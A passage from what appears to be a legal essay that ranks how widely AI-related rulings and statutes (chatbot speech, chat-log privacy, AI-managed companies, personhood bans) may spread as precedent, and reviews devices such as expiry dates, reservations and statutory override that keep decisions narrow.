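A ruling that chatbot output is protected speech would be the most likely to spread, by a clear margin. It would affect almost any law about what a model may write, and AI companies would have reason to cite it whenever they disputed one. The only thing it lacks is reliance by companies, which would come once they had designed products around it. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*, which left the question open, is much less likely to spread.

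The third-party description ranks second more for its wording than for *Heppner*'s result. It resembles the language of Fourth Amendment cases, so prosecutors who want chat logs without a warrant have a strong reason to use it.

AI-managed companies rank third, assuming Delaware passes its bill. Owners and other states would both gain if those states copied it, but its liability shield is less certain than the tax benefit that helped the LLC spread. The product label ranks fourth because state courts would have to adopt it one by one, as they did the economic loss rule, over the objections of companies that can afford to resist.

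The rule that a company is responsible for its software ranks near the bottom. Courts will probably accept it almost everywhere, but *Moffatt* would have little to do with that because it applied an existing rule about careless statements. The inventor and author cases come last because their reasoning depends heavily on the wording of patent and copyright statutes.

A crude score, with two points for each high rating and one for each medium, gives the same order. Speech scores eight, the third-party description five, AI-managed companies and the product label four each, personhood bans three, company responsibility two, and the inventor and author rule one. These numbers deserve little weight, partly because constitutional rulings tend to be hard to reverse, so those two columns overlap. Without the constitutional column, speech still leads with six points, but the next three decisions tie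 at four. The ranking is therefore fairly secure at the top and bottom but not in the middle.

The low rating for who gains from personhood bans is the most open to dispute. No industry needs these bans, yet legislators in several states have taken them up. They copied one another's wording because it was easy and few organised groups objected. If spread meant only the number of legislatures that take up a text, the bans would rank near the top. They rank lower here because judges and lawyers have made little use of them on other questions, though that could change.

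The rating for repeat players in the third-party row is also debatable, because AI companies and large law firms want users to trust chatbots and may prove more persistent than prosecutors. If the table rated only the European directive, which is harder to reverse than a state ruling, the product label would be rated as highly as the third-party description.

A more basic weakness is that tests designed after the event can be made to fit. *Santa Clara* and *Zeran* score highly partly because the tests are based on them. The tests also fit some rulings that did not last. *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* used a general category, "publisher", but it hurt the online services and was gone before anyone had time to rely on it. The Australian ruling that an AI system could be an inventor had no industry support, and the patent office opposed it. *Zeran* also shows that a ruling can spread widely without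 a constitutional ground. A fairer trial would apply the tests to a random sample of old rulings, most of which are now forgotten.

### What keeps a decision narrow

A law with an *expiry date* lapses unless lawmakers renew it, but they often do. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years. Internet companies and their customers wanted the ban to continue, and Congress extended it several times before making it permanent in 2016. Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, and gun owners had campaigned hard against that ban. If that pattern holds, an expiry date would be a weak limit on Delaware's AI-managed companies, whose owners would ask for an extension. It might do more to limit the personhood bans, which have no such group behind them.

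Drafters can also limit a definition to one chapter of the law or one use of a word. Delaware's draft, for example, lets "person" include an AI agent only in the role of manager. Courts usually respect such limits, but a limited change can still affect how they read other laws. In 1991 Congress changed what workers had to prove about an employer's motive under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. It did not amend similar laws, although a House committee expected courts to read them the same way. Widiss recounts that the Supreme Court later treated this omission as deliberate and applied a different standard to age discrimination. A court could similarly reason that if Delaware had to declare software the legal agent of one type of company, software must not be a legal agent anywhere else. Drafters who do not want that inference should rule it out in the text.

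*Explicit reservations* often fail to constrain later judges who find them inconvenient. The one in *Santa Clara* lasted only three years. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which ended Florida's presidential recount, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances", but a federal appeals court has since relied on the case in another ballot-counting dispute.

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on TikTok has a similar reservation. The justices called their analysis narrow and repeated an old warning that judges facing new technology should not "embarrass the future". The ruling is less than two years old, so it's too early to know whether lower courts will respect the limit. A more encouraging sign is that the Ninth Circuit refused in 2026 to treat its own earlier assumptions about Section 230 as holdings, since a reservation works when a later judge goes back and reads the opinion.

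Federal appeals courts issue most of their opinions as *unpublished*, which means that they decide the case but do not bind later panels. This keeps a hurried ruling on a new technology from becoming law for several states. Lawyers can still find the ruling through research services, and since 2007 the federal rules have let them cite new unpublished opinions in any federal appeals court. On a new question, these may be the only appellate opinions available. Lawyers complain that the practice lets a court treat similar cases differently without explaining why.

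*Statutory override* is formally the strongest of these devices, but Congress now uses it rarely, and shadow precedents weaken it. Broughman and Widiss found that citations to a ruling fell faster after Congress rejected it as wrong than after Congress merely updated or clarified the law, and research services flag such rejections sooner. A legislature that wants to override an AI ruling should therefore name the ruling in the statute and state which parts of its reasoning no longer apply. Acting quickly also helps, as when Congress replaced *Prodigy* before an industry had grown up around it.

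Narrow rulings leave the law uncertain. A company that sells a tutoring chatbot across the United States may not know for years whether it faces strict liability in a given state, and must insure against the worst case or stay out of that state. A company such as Workday can also afford to litigate the same question many times, while most job applicants cannot, so a series of narrow rulings can help the same frequent litigants who would gain from a broad one.

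Hathaway's suggestion of a looser stare decisis would partly solve this problem. Judges could give a clear answer now and revise it more readily later, though people would have less reason to rely on it. The case for narrow rulings is strongest for the First Amendment, because legislators cannot correct a mistake there and few people yet depend on any answer. It is much weaker for a question such as whether an airline must honour what its chatbot tells a customer, because a clear rule would help people immediately and an ordinary statute could correct it.
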